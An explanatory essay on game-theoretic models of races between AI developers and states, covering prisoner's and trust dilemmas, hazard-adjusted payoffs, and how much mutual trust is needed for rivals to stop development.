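# When competing AI developers race and when they stop: danger, patience and trust in game-theoretic models

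## What does it mean for AI developers to race, and what could make them stop?

In an AI race, several companies or countries each try to build the most capable AI before the others do. Economists and game theorists study such races with small mathematical models in which each developer does what serves it best, given what it expects its rivals to do. In some of these models, unlike in ordinary competition, development itself may cause a disaster that ruins every developer at once, including the careful ones. Researchers use these models to work out when developers who know of that danger keep going and when they stop. Below, "race" means develop at full speed, "stop" means end development for good, and "pace" means develop only as fast as safety work advances.

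The heads of two leading AI developers described the difficulty of slowing down at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in. He said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In another session, with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei thought that AI might outdo people at everything within one or two years, and said that he would rather have the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace,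 and that an enforceable deal for both sides to slow down would be very hard to get, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask why coordination is hard if each firm would slow down provided that its rivals did. They quote Amodei as endorsing a pause with the words "I would prefer that". Transformer, the source they cite, also attributes the words to him, but as agreement with Hassabis's remark about a slightly slower pace. The Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, attributes them to Hassabis, as does Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, and in both transcripts the subject is a longer timeline, not a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's question still stands after this correction, but it changes a little. Amodei said he was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work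 out the competition between the two of them, and his doubt was about China. Fudenberg and Koh note that the two players in their model may be countries as well as firms. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that by September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace.

### A race as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. For example, two developers, A and B, each choose once between stopping and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

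| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to stop, A's best reply is to stop, which brings it 4 instead of the 3 it would get by racing. If A expects B to race, its best reply is to race, which brings it 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria, one in which both stop and one in which both race. Both developers would be better off if both stopped, with 4 each instead of 1, but when both are racing, a developer that stops alone falls from 1 to 0.

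Changing a single payoff can change the equilibria. If racing against a rival that has stopped gave a payoff of 5 instead of 3, racing would be the best reply to anything B might do, and the only equilibrium left would be for both to race.

Timing can also change the outcome. Suppose that, in the original table, A chooses first and B sees the choice. If A stops, B compares 4 with 3 and stops as well. If A races, B races. A can work this out in advance, so it compares 4 with 1 and stops. Theorists use the term backward induction for this reasoning from the last move to the first. The developers avoid the race because A no longer has to guess what B will do. (With the 5 in the table, they would still race, because B would race even after A had stopped, and A, foreseeing this, would race from the start.) Real developers can continue or stop at every moment, so a strategy becomes a full plan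 for what to do after anything the developer might have seen so far. News of a rival's stop may also arrive late, and the delay hurts the developer that stopped first.

A may also be unsure what sort of rival it faces. Let both choose at the same time again, and let A believe with probability p that B is a developer with the payoffs in the table that will in fact stop. With probability 1 − p, B is a never-stopping type, which races whatever happens, perhaps because it does not believe in the danger. Then:

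- stopping gives A an expected payoff of 4p, because it gets 4 from the willing rival and 0 from the other;
- racing gives A 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p.

Stopping is better for A only if p is above one half. At p = 0.4, stopping is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 1.8, so A races, even though it would gladly stop alongside a willing rival and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is one. B is making the same calculation about A, so doubt alone can keep both developers racing even if both would like to stop. Because B may race even if it is willing to stop, A has to consider both whether B is willing and whether B believes that A is.

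### What a dangerous profit is worth

The payoffs in the table were assumed. Models of a race over time calculate them from a flow profit, which is profit per unit of time, such as a billion dollars a year for as long as the business lasts. They then use two rates to convert that flow into a single number.

One is the discount rate, r, at which a developer values later profit less than earlier profit. A profit of 1 that arrives in t years counts today as e^(−rt). With r = 0.1 that is 0.90 for a profit one year away and 0.37 for a profit ten years away. A constant profit of 1 per year, for ever and without danger, is worth the sum of all these discounted amounts:

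$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1}{r} = 10.$$

The other is the hazard rate, λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 per year does not make disaster certain within the year. It means a chance of roughly 1 in 365 on any given day, for those who have come through the days before. The chance of getting through t years is e^(−λt), which comes to 37 per cent for one year, 14 per cent for two and 5 per cent for three; the average wait until disaster is 1/λ, here one year. (The figure of 1 makes the arithmetic easy. It is not an estimate of the danger from AI.)

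A developer in danger collects the profit of year t only if disaster has not struck by then, so each amount shrinks twice, once for being late and once for being uncertain:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1}{r+\lambda} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.91.$$

The same stream of profit that was worth 10 in safety is worth 0.91 in danger. In the formula the hazard rate simply adds to the discount rate, and a developer that expects to be wiped out soon values the future much as a very impatient one does. Smaller hazards do damage as well:

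| Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving one year | Value of a profit of 1 per year, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9.09 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.91 |

A more patient developer has more to lose. An impatient developer with r = 1 values the safe stream at only 1, and a hazard rate of 1 cuts that to 0.5. It loses half the value, while the patient developer loses nine tenths.

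Fudenberg and Koh use the same ingredients in a more general form. In their model neither profit nor hazard need be constant: a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and the hazard may grow as technology advances. Firm i's payoff is

$$U_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-rs-\Lambda_s}\,\pi(\text{own technology},\ \text{rival's technology})\,ds,$$

where π is the flow profit at time s and Λ is the hazard added up from the start until s, so that e^(−Λ) is the chance of having survived so far. One way to picture the danger is as a tripwire at some unknown level of technology. A constant hazard rate then means that having come this far safely is no evidence about whether the next step is safe.

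The formula counts only the firms' profits, not harm to anyone else. The firms are cautious only because they would earn nothing after the disaster. The model therefore tests how much restraint self-interest can produce without conscience or law. A developer that also cared about the public would have more reason to stop.

### Why a rival's restraint has value

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. The current risk depends only on the most advanced developer, whose capability is called the frontier. A firm that stops developing keeps earning from what it has already built, and the danger ends once every firm has stopped.

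In a simplified example where technology does not affect profit, two developers each earn 1 per year, with r = 0.1 and λ = 1. If both race, each one's expected future profits are worth 0.91 today. If only one stops, its profits are still worth 0.91, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier and the hazard continues as before. If both stop, each one's profits are worth 10. A developer that stops alone therefore gains no safety, but if its rival stops too, it gains about 9. In an ordinary market, a firm wants a competitor to slow down because that leaves it more customers. An AI developer has a second and possibly much larger reason, which is that the competitor's work could end its own business.

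The value of that restraint falls quickly with delay. Suppose a developer stops today and its rival follows six months later. The first developer faces danger for those six months and then, if no disaster has occurred, receives its payoff of 10. The whole prospect is worth 6.15 today. If the rival takes a full year, it is worth 3.94.

Once the model includes the market again, developers are again tempted to race, because one that stops alone loses profit to a rival that keeps improving. While the danger is small relative to the gains from continuing, Fudenberg and Koh's firms prefer to continue whatever the rival does. Once the danger is large, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops, and neither wants to stop first.

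### Where the models come from

Most of the modelling techniques are older than the concern about AI. According to Fudenberg and Koh, economists such as Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz were modelling competition to develop a new technology by about 1980, with firms that decided only once how much to invest. Later in the 1980s, Fudenberg and several co-authors, and separately Christopher Harris and John Vickers, studied patent races in which firms respond to each other's progress, so that a firm that falls behind may give up or leap ahead. These studies were mostly about who wins and how hard the firms try. When the technology could cause a disaster that harms all the competitors, the focus shifts to how far they develop it before anyone stops.

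The idea that each side is reluctant to stop first comes from the war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides but each hopes the other will give in. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974, and economists later applied it to firms in a declining industry, each waiting for the other to leave. The idea of a rival who never stops comes from work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982 on opponents who might not be rational. Fudenberg and Koh call this rival the "crazy type". Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman brought AI into this literature in the 2010s with a model in which developers decide only once how much safety to give up for speed, so none can watch a rival stop and then follow.

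### Danger, patience and trust

Whether developers in these models race or stop depends largely on danger, patience and trust. Danger is the hazard rate λ and how it changes as the frontier advances. Patience is measured by the discount rate r, with a lower rate meaning a more patient developer. Trust is the probability p that a developer assigns to its rival being the kind that would stop under the right conditions. It is often more convenient to write trust as odds, ℓ = p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh used the word in this sense in a July 2026 draft of their paper, where it meant belief in the rival's rationality. A developer can dislike its rival and still be nearly sure that the rival would stop. It can also hold different beliefs about different rivals, as Amodei did at Davos about Hassabis and about China.

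## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

In the invented payoffs above, raising one number from 3 to 5 removed the equilibrium in which both developers stop. That number is what a developer gets by racing while its rival stops, and much of the disagreement about AI races comes down to its size. Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters, shown here from A's side:

| | B stops | B races |
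|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | R | S |
| **A races** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. B has the same four payoffs with the roles reversed.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, as it was with the 5 in the table. With T = 12, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0, each developer ends up with 1, although they could have had 10 each.

The game is a trust dilemma if R is the highest payoff and P is higher than S, as in the earlier example with the 3. A trust dilemma therefore differs from a prisoner's dilemma only in whether T or R is larger.

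Two other orderings appear in models of AI races. If R > T and S > P, each developer stops whatever the other does. If T > P > R > S, an ordering called deadlock, each developer races and both prefer this to both stopping. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. The dilemma in that game comes from danger that builds up over many rounds. Two players who always choose safety expect a total of 59 each. Two players who never choose safety each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so the safe pair does better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent.

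### How much trust is enough

With p again as the probability that B stops, stopping is worth pR + (1 − p)S to A and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P, so stopping is at least as good if

$$p(R-T) \ge (1-p)(P-S).$$

In a trust dilemma R − T is positive, so dividing by it and by 1 − p gives the odds that A needs:

$$\ell = \frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{P-S}{R-T}.$$

The numerator is what A loses by stopping if B races, and the denominator is what A gains by stopping if B also stops. With R = 10, T = 6, P = 1 and S = 0, the odds that B will stop must be at least 1/4, which is a probability of 20 per cent. Stopping can therefore be A's better choice even if A thinks B will probably race, because A gains 4 if B stops and loses only 1 if B races.

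The trust needed rises steeply as T approaches R:

| T (with R = 10, P = 1, S = 0) | Odds needed | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 11% |
| 6 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 9.99 | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | no finite odds | A is indifferent even when certain |
| above 10 | none | no amount is enough |

A trust dilemma with T at 9.9 is in practice hard to tell from a prisoner's dilemma, since few rivals are 91 per cent sure that the other will hold back. The formula applies to a single choice, and in a race over time the threshold also depends on how soon each side learns what the other has done.

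### The argument that states face a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. The race is to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race assume that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

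Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what else follows from them. A project to build such a weapon would be large and hard to hide, and a rival that discovered it would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive lead only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of it would also have the same advantage over their own country's institutions. They conclude that the United States and China would each prefer that neither country build it.

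Their payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell of their table, as their text requires. The trust needed is then 11 per cent. They add that the trust needed falls as the gap between R and P widens, so checks on a treaty could be "far from perfect". That holds if T and S stay fixed. With R = 10 and P = 1, raising T from 2 to 9.9 leaves the gap at 9 but raises the trust needed from 11 to 91 per cent.

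The threshold can be high. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. The threshold is this high because the example treats a rival's victory as no better than human extinction, which makes stopping alone disastrous.

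Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a trust dilemma in stages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is for them AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with the payoffs that they attribute to supporters of a race and change one at a time:

| What they take into account | T | R | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
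| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| The dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| Doubt that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | indifferent even when certain |
| The benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The first change, cutting P from 2 to 1, reflects several dangers, including loss of control, misuse, preventive war and weaker nuclear deterrence. It makes a race worse, but T is still above R, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second change lowers T because a winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate, since rivals could steal or copy the model or sabotage the project.

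Only the last change produces a trust dilemma, and it is also the most open to challenge. The extra value in R comes partly from joint safety research, inspections and enforceable agreements, so two countries that each held back without an agreement would not get all of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of their numbers, not their exact values, so the 33 per cent is only an illustration. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

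### One model that contains both games

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four variables:

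- v₁, the payoff to the country that comes first (A in the original);
- v₂, the payoff to the other country (B in the original);
- x, the chance that a country at baseline pace comes first against one that accelerates, which is below one half;
- c, the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

Accelerating while the rival does not is worth an extra

$$g = (0.5-x)(v_1-v_2)$$

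before counting the danger. If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and both countries keeping to the baseline becomes an equilibrium. Putting their payoffs into the formula for trust gives P − S = g and R − T = c − g, so the probability needed is simply g/c.

For example, if v₁ = 10, v₂ = 2 and x = 0.25, then g = 2. If the loss from the danger is 1, both countries accelerate. If the loss is 4, each needs to be 50 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same, and if the loss is 10, 20 per cent is enough. Despite the report's title, its model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues do not estimate which one the United States and China are in. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*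 (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both choose sabotage.

Countries can have reason to keep holding back if they choose repeatedly, even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and if either accelerates, both do so in every later round. If progress before AGI earns nothing, the condition for lasting restraint is that c exceeds g times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With g = 2 and a 10 per cent chance per round, c need only exceed 0.2. A country that accelerates first is ahead for one round, in which AGI probably won't arrive, and then faces a full race. This threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

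### A frontrunner and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, allow one country to be ahead. Each of the two either races or pauses, and these variables set the payoffs:

- Δ, the frontrunner's lead;
- W, the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, where a safe win is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W;
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against that safe win of 1;
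- σ, the technological uncertainty, which makes both the lead and extra speed count for less;
- s, the chance that the winner's system is safe, which is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced.

The 15 per cent chance of disaster is the authors' reading of surveys of AI researchers. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a country pauses alongside a pausing rival when

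$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1,$$

and pauses even against a racing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)q-1.$$

For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. A mutual pause can therefore be an equilibrium once an uncontrolled system would be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Their payoffs also give the trust needed:

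| C | What a country does | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | races whatever the rival does | no amount is enough |
| 2 | pauses if the rival is likely to | 79% |
| 4 | pauses if the rival is likely enough to | 31% |
| 6 | pauses on a small chance that the rival will | 13% |
| 9 | pauses whatever the rival does | none |

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. With W = 0.7, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

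The problem changes when one country leads by so much that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. At C = 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, since it would still win 62 per cent of the time against a racing laggard. The laggard races because that raises its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Once C passes about 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause, and neither country needs to trust the other.

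In the formulas, one country always wins even if both pause, so a mutual pause makes the contest slower and safer but does not end development. A country that pauses alone still has some chance of winning (18 per cent at parity), and a safe win ends the danger, so a high enough C makes a country pause even when its rival races. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the losing country might carry on and build its own system.

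Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that more people take the risk seriously, while C measures how bad a government thinks disaster would be compared with how good it thinks winning would be. They themselves say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary of the work, describes whether the conditions hold today as "a separate question".

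### What decides which game it is

A smaller model with invented numbers helps separate the assumptions behind these answers. Suppose that stopping means nobody builds the dangerous system, and that this outcome is worth 0. A developer gains 1 if it builds the system first and safely, and loses L if its rival does so instead. A racer's system causes a disaster with probability d, in which case each developer loses D.

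If only the first system can cause disaster, racing alone is worth T = (1 − d) − dD. Since R is 0, the game becomes a trust dilemma when

$$d > \frac{1}{1+D}.$$

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1 per cent.

L does not appear in this condition because a rival that has stopped for good will not win, so fear of its victory is no reason to race against it. That fear does raise the trust a developer needs before it will stop, because it makes stopping alone worse. With d = 20 per cent and D = 9, a developer needs 44 per cent trust if L = 1 and 71 per cent if L = 5.

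A safe win for the rival matters more in the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues. Someone wins in these models even if both developers hold back, so a developer that races while its rival holds back does reduce the chance that the rival comes first. Two people can therefore agree about every danger but disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because one takes holding back to mean a permanent halt and the other takes it to mean a slower contest.

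The answer changes again if the loser's system can also cause disaster. When both developers race, there are two chances of disaster instead of one, and at d = 20 per cent the total risk is 36 per cent. With D = 9 and L = 1, stopping while the rival races is worth −2.6 and racing too is worth −3.24, so a developer stops whatever its rival does. With L = 5 the figures are −5.8 and −4.52, and a developer again races if it expects its rival to. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this second source of danger because only the frontier matters in it.

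### The best case for each view

In both games, a country does worse by stopping alone than by racing against a rival that also races (P is above S). The common argument that a country that stops will fall behind therefore doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected to an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than 53 billion dollars and warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, one has to argue that the United States should race even if China had stopped and could prove it.

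A better argument for that view is that T, the payoff from racing alone, may be high. The first country to build AGI might gain great wealth and military power, and might think disaster unlikely. In the small model with D = 9 and a 5 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.5 and stopping together is worth 0, so a country would race even if it were sure its rival would stop. The argument is stronger still if the alternative is only a slower race, which the rival might win.

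On the other side, Katzke and Futerman's best point is that the prize and the danger grow together. The more completely a system could defeat every rival, the worse it would be to lose control of it, so a supporter of racing cannot raise the value of winning without also raising D. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. If that risk arises only when both countries race, it lowers P, which reduces the trust needed to stop in a trust dilemma but does not turn a prisoner's dilemma into one. It can change the game only if it also lowers T, for instance because a country that has stopped might attack one that is still racing.

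If a mutual stop really would end development, the argument for a trust dilemma is stronger than the argument for a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose a government puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent and thinks disaster at least nine times as bad as winning is good. It should prefer to stop if its rival also stops, however much it fears that rival's victory. If the two sides would only slow down rather than stop, the answer depends on how much speed improves the chance of winning, which none of these works measures.

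The difference affects what an agreement must contain. In a trust dilemma, it may be enough for each side to verify that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still want to cheat, so the agreement also needs penalties. With T = 12, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0, a penalty of 6 for racing alone would lower T to 6 and turn the game into a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by stopping if it thinks the other is more than 20 per cent likely to stop.

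Two countries may also disagree about the danger, which Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose, in their model with g = 2, that one country puts the loss from the danger at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The first would hold back if it were 20 per cent sure that its rival would too. The second, like the never-stopping type, accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do, and if the first knows this, it accelerates too.

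## How much trust does it take to end a race?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer doubt whether its rival would ever stop. The rival is rational with probability p, which measures trust. Otherwise, it is the never-stopping type, which keeps racing even after it learns that the other developer has stopped. Each developer knows only its own type. Below, "stoppable" means that a developer would stop under the right conditions.

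Fudenberg and Koh titled this part of their paper "Trust" in the July 2026 draft and renamed it "Perceived rationality" in August, but they kept the word "trust" in the abstract and the main result. "Trust" suits the question here better, because a developer wants to know whether its rival would stop, and a perfectly rational rival might not stop.

### Five outcomes and their values

The amount of trust needed to end a race depends on what each outcome is worth. In this part of the model, the hazard rate λ is constant. A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If a developer stops, its rival finds out after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate.

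The example uses r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and ω = 0.5, with time measured in years, so news of a stop takes two years on average. The five values come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's charts and are not estimates of real quantities.

Suppose that the two developers are level and that each now earns 1 per year. A constant profit of 1 in danger is worth 1/(r + λ). If the profit also grows, the growth rate comes off the sum in the denominator, and if it shrinks, the rate of decline is added to it. This gives the five values:

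- **Race forever.** Both developers advance, so profit grows at α − β while the danger continues. The value is 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85, or 1.18.
- **Stop unanswered.** The developer stops but its rival never does. Its profit shrinks at rate β and the danger continues, so the value is 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35, or 0.74.
- **Stop first.** The developer stops, and its stoppable rival follows when the news arrives. Until then the developer is in the same position as after an unanswered stop. Afterwards it has a safe profit, worth 1/r for each unit of profit it still earns. The value is (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) = 6/1.85, or 3.24.
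- **Wait for confirmation.** The rival has already stopped, but the developer does not know it and races on until the news arrives. Its profit grows at rate α in the meantime. The value is (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω) = 6/1.1, or 5.45.
- **Stop together.** Both stop now and the danger ends at once. The value is 1/r, or 10.

A stoppable developer that learns that its rival has stopped always stops immediately, because λ is larger than α. In the example, stopping would give it a safe profit worth 10, while racing on alone forever would be worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

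Fudenberg and Koh also state the condition r > α − β, which the numbers in their example do not meet (r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25). The example still works because all five values are finite without the condition.

### The trust needed to stop together

Suppose that both developers, if they are stoppable, plan to stop today. Developer A can keep to the plan or race on until it has confirmation that B has stopped. A's payoffs are:

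| | B is stoppable and stops today | B never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops today** | 10 | 0.74 |
| **A waits for confirmation** | 5.45 | 1.18 |

These are the four payoffs R, S, T and P of the two-by-two game, and R is larger than T, so A faces a trust dilemma. The formula for the critical odds, (P − S)/(R − T), gives the joint-stop threshold:

$$\ell_{\text{joint}}=\frac{\text{race forever}-\text{stop unanswered}}{\text{stop together}-\text{wait for confirmation}}=\frac{1.18-0.74}{10-5.45}\approx 0.096.$$

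Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9 per cent. A should therefore stop even if it thinks there is a 91 per cent chance that B will race forever, provided that B would stop today if it were stoppable. If A stops and B never does, A loses only 0.44, because racing against such a rival is worth little anyway, whereas A loses 4.55 if it waits when B has already stopped. With these numbers, the chance that confirmation arrives before disaster is only one in three.

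A could also wait for a few months and then stop without confirmation. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is never the best way to break the plan if ω, the speed at which news travels, is at least as large as β. The longer B is silent, the more likely it is that B is the never-stopping type, so once A has begun to wait, it has a growing reason to keep waiting. If ω is smaller than β, the best way to break the plan is to stop after a short delay, and the threshold stays at its value for ω equal to β, which in the example is 0.074, or trust of about 7 per cent.

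### The trust needed to stop first

The calculation changes if a stoppable B will stop only after it has seen A stop. Racing is then worth 1.18 to A whichever kind of rival it has, because a B that is waiting for A also races. If A stops, it gets 3.24 from a stoppable rival and 0.74 from a never-stopping one. Putting 3.24 in place of R and 1.18 in place of T gives the first-stop threshold:

$$\ell_{\text{first}}=\frac{\text{race forever}-\text{stop unanswered}}{\text{stop first}-\text{race forever}}=\frac{1.18-0.74}{3.24-1.18}\approx 0.211.$$

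The trust required is then about 17 per cent. Stopping first still lowers A's payoff by 0.44 if the rival does not follow, but it now raises it by only 2.07 if the rival is stoppable, because A must survive a long delay while its profit shrinks. If the average delay is more than 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing even against a rival that is certainly stoppable, so no amount of trust makes it worthwhile.

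### Low, medium and high trust

The two thresholds divide trust into three zones. The table gives A's expected payoff at one level of trust in each zone:

| | 5% trust | 15% trust | 50% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If a stoppable B stops today:* | | | |
| A stops today | 1.20 | 2.13 | 5.37 |
| A waits for confirmation | 1.39 | 1.82 | 3.32 |
| *If a stoppable B waits for A:* | | | |
| A stops first | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.99 |
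| A races forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

**When trust is low (below about 9 per cent)**, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. At 5 per cent trust, A would rather wait for confirmation that B has stopped than stop now, even if a stoppable B were stopping at that moment. B reasons the same way, so neither stops and neither gets the confirmation it is waiting for.

Staggered or random stopping dates do not help. At any moment without news of a stop, waiting is better for a developer than stopping by 0.44 if its rival is the never-stopping type. If the rival is stoppable, stopping is better by at most 4.55, whatever the rival plans. This limit allows for the chance that news of an earlier stop would already have arrived. When the odds that the rival is stoppable are below 0.096, the possible gain of 4.55 is too unlikely to make up for the loss of 0.44.

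**At medium trust (about 9 to 17 per cent)**, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. At 15 per cent trust, A prefers to stop today if it expects a stoppable B to do the same (2.13 against 1.82), but prefers to race if it expects a stoppable B to wait for A to stop first (1.18 against 1.12). The two cases differ only in what A expects a stoppable B to do.

Developers in this zone therefore need a stopping date that both of them know, because neither will stop first without one. Stopping together today is an equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that stopping together at any later date is one too, because neither developer learns anything about its rival before then. A later date makes disaster more likely, though. In the example, if the developers settle on a date one year away, there is a 63 per cent chance that disaster strikes first.

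**High trust (above about 17 per cent).** Endless racing by both developers is no longer an equilibrium, because each would do better by stopping first. Some risk of it remains, since a developer may hold back in the hope that its rival will stop without being prompted. Fudenberg and Koh prove that

$$P(\text{both race forever, given that both are stoppable})\le\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{first}}}{\ell}\right)^2.$$

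To see where the square comes from, suppose that a stoppable B holds out forever with probability s unless it sees A stop. The odds that A faces a stoppable rival that holds out, rather than a never-stopping one, are ℓ times s. If these odds are above the first-stop threshold, ℓ_first, A does better by stopping than by holding out, so it will eventually stop. An endless race between stoppable developers is therefore possible only if each holds out with a probability of at most ℓ_first/ℓ. They decide independently, so the probability that both hold out is at most the square of this ratio. At 50 per cent trust, ℓ is 1, so each holds out with a probability of at most 21 per cent, and both do with a probability of at most about 4 per cent.

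Just above the threshold, the guarantee is weak. At 20 per cent trust, the limit is still 71 per cent. Stopping together immediately is still an equilibrium here too, so developers that can settle on a date do not need to rely on the limit.

These percentages are specific to this example, in which the danger is very high. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1 and everything else unchanged, the developers race to ruin in every equilibrium if trust is below about 38 per cent. When the danger is smaller, stopping together has less advantage over racing on, and a developer loses more by stopping if others don't follow.

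The thresholds also depend on the danger ending when development does. If the danger stayed at λ = 1 after both developers stopped, stopping together would be worth 1/1.1, or 0.91, less than the 1.18 from racing forever. Neither developer would then stop, however much it trusted the other.

### Why faster detection can help or hurt

A developer finds it easier to stop first if its rival would learn of the stop sooner, because the rival would then follow sooner and the dangerous interval would be shorter. As ω rises, the value of stopping first rises towards 10, so the developer needs less trust to stop.

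Faster news has the opposite effect on a plan to stop together. Each developer loses less by racing on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so it has a stronger reason to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If news were instant, a developer would lose nothing by waiting, and a plan for both to stop at the same moment would fail at any level of trust short of certainty.

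The table shows how much trust each way of stopping needs. The last column is for two developers whose odds are fixed at 0.09, equivalent to trust of about 8 per cent.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Equilibria at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (ω = 0.25) | 7% | 30% | joint stopping or endless racing |
| 2 years (ω = 0.5) | 9% | 17% | endless racing only |
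| 1 year (ω = 1) | 12% | 11% | endless racing only |
| 6 months (ω = 2) | 18% | 8% | endless racing by both is ruled out |
| none | no amount short of certainty | 5% | endless racing by both is ruled out |

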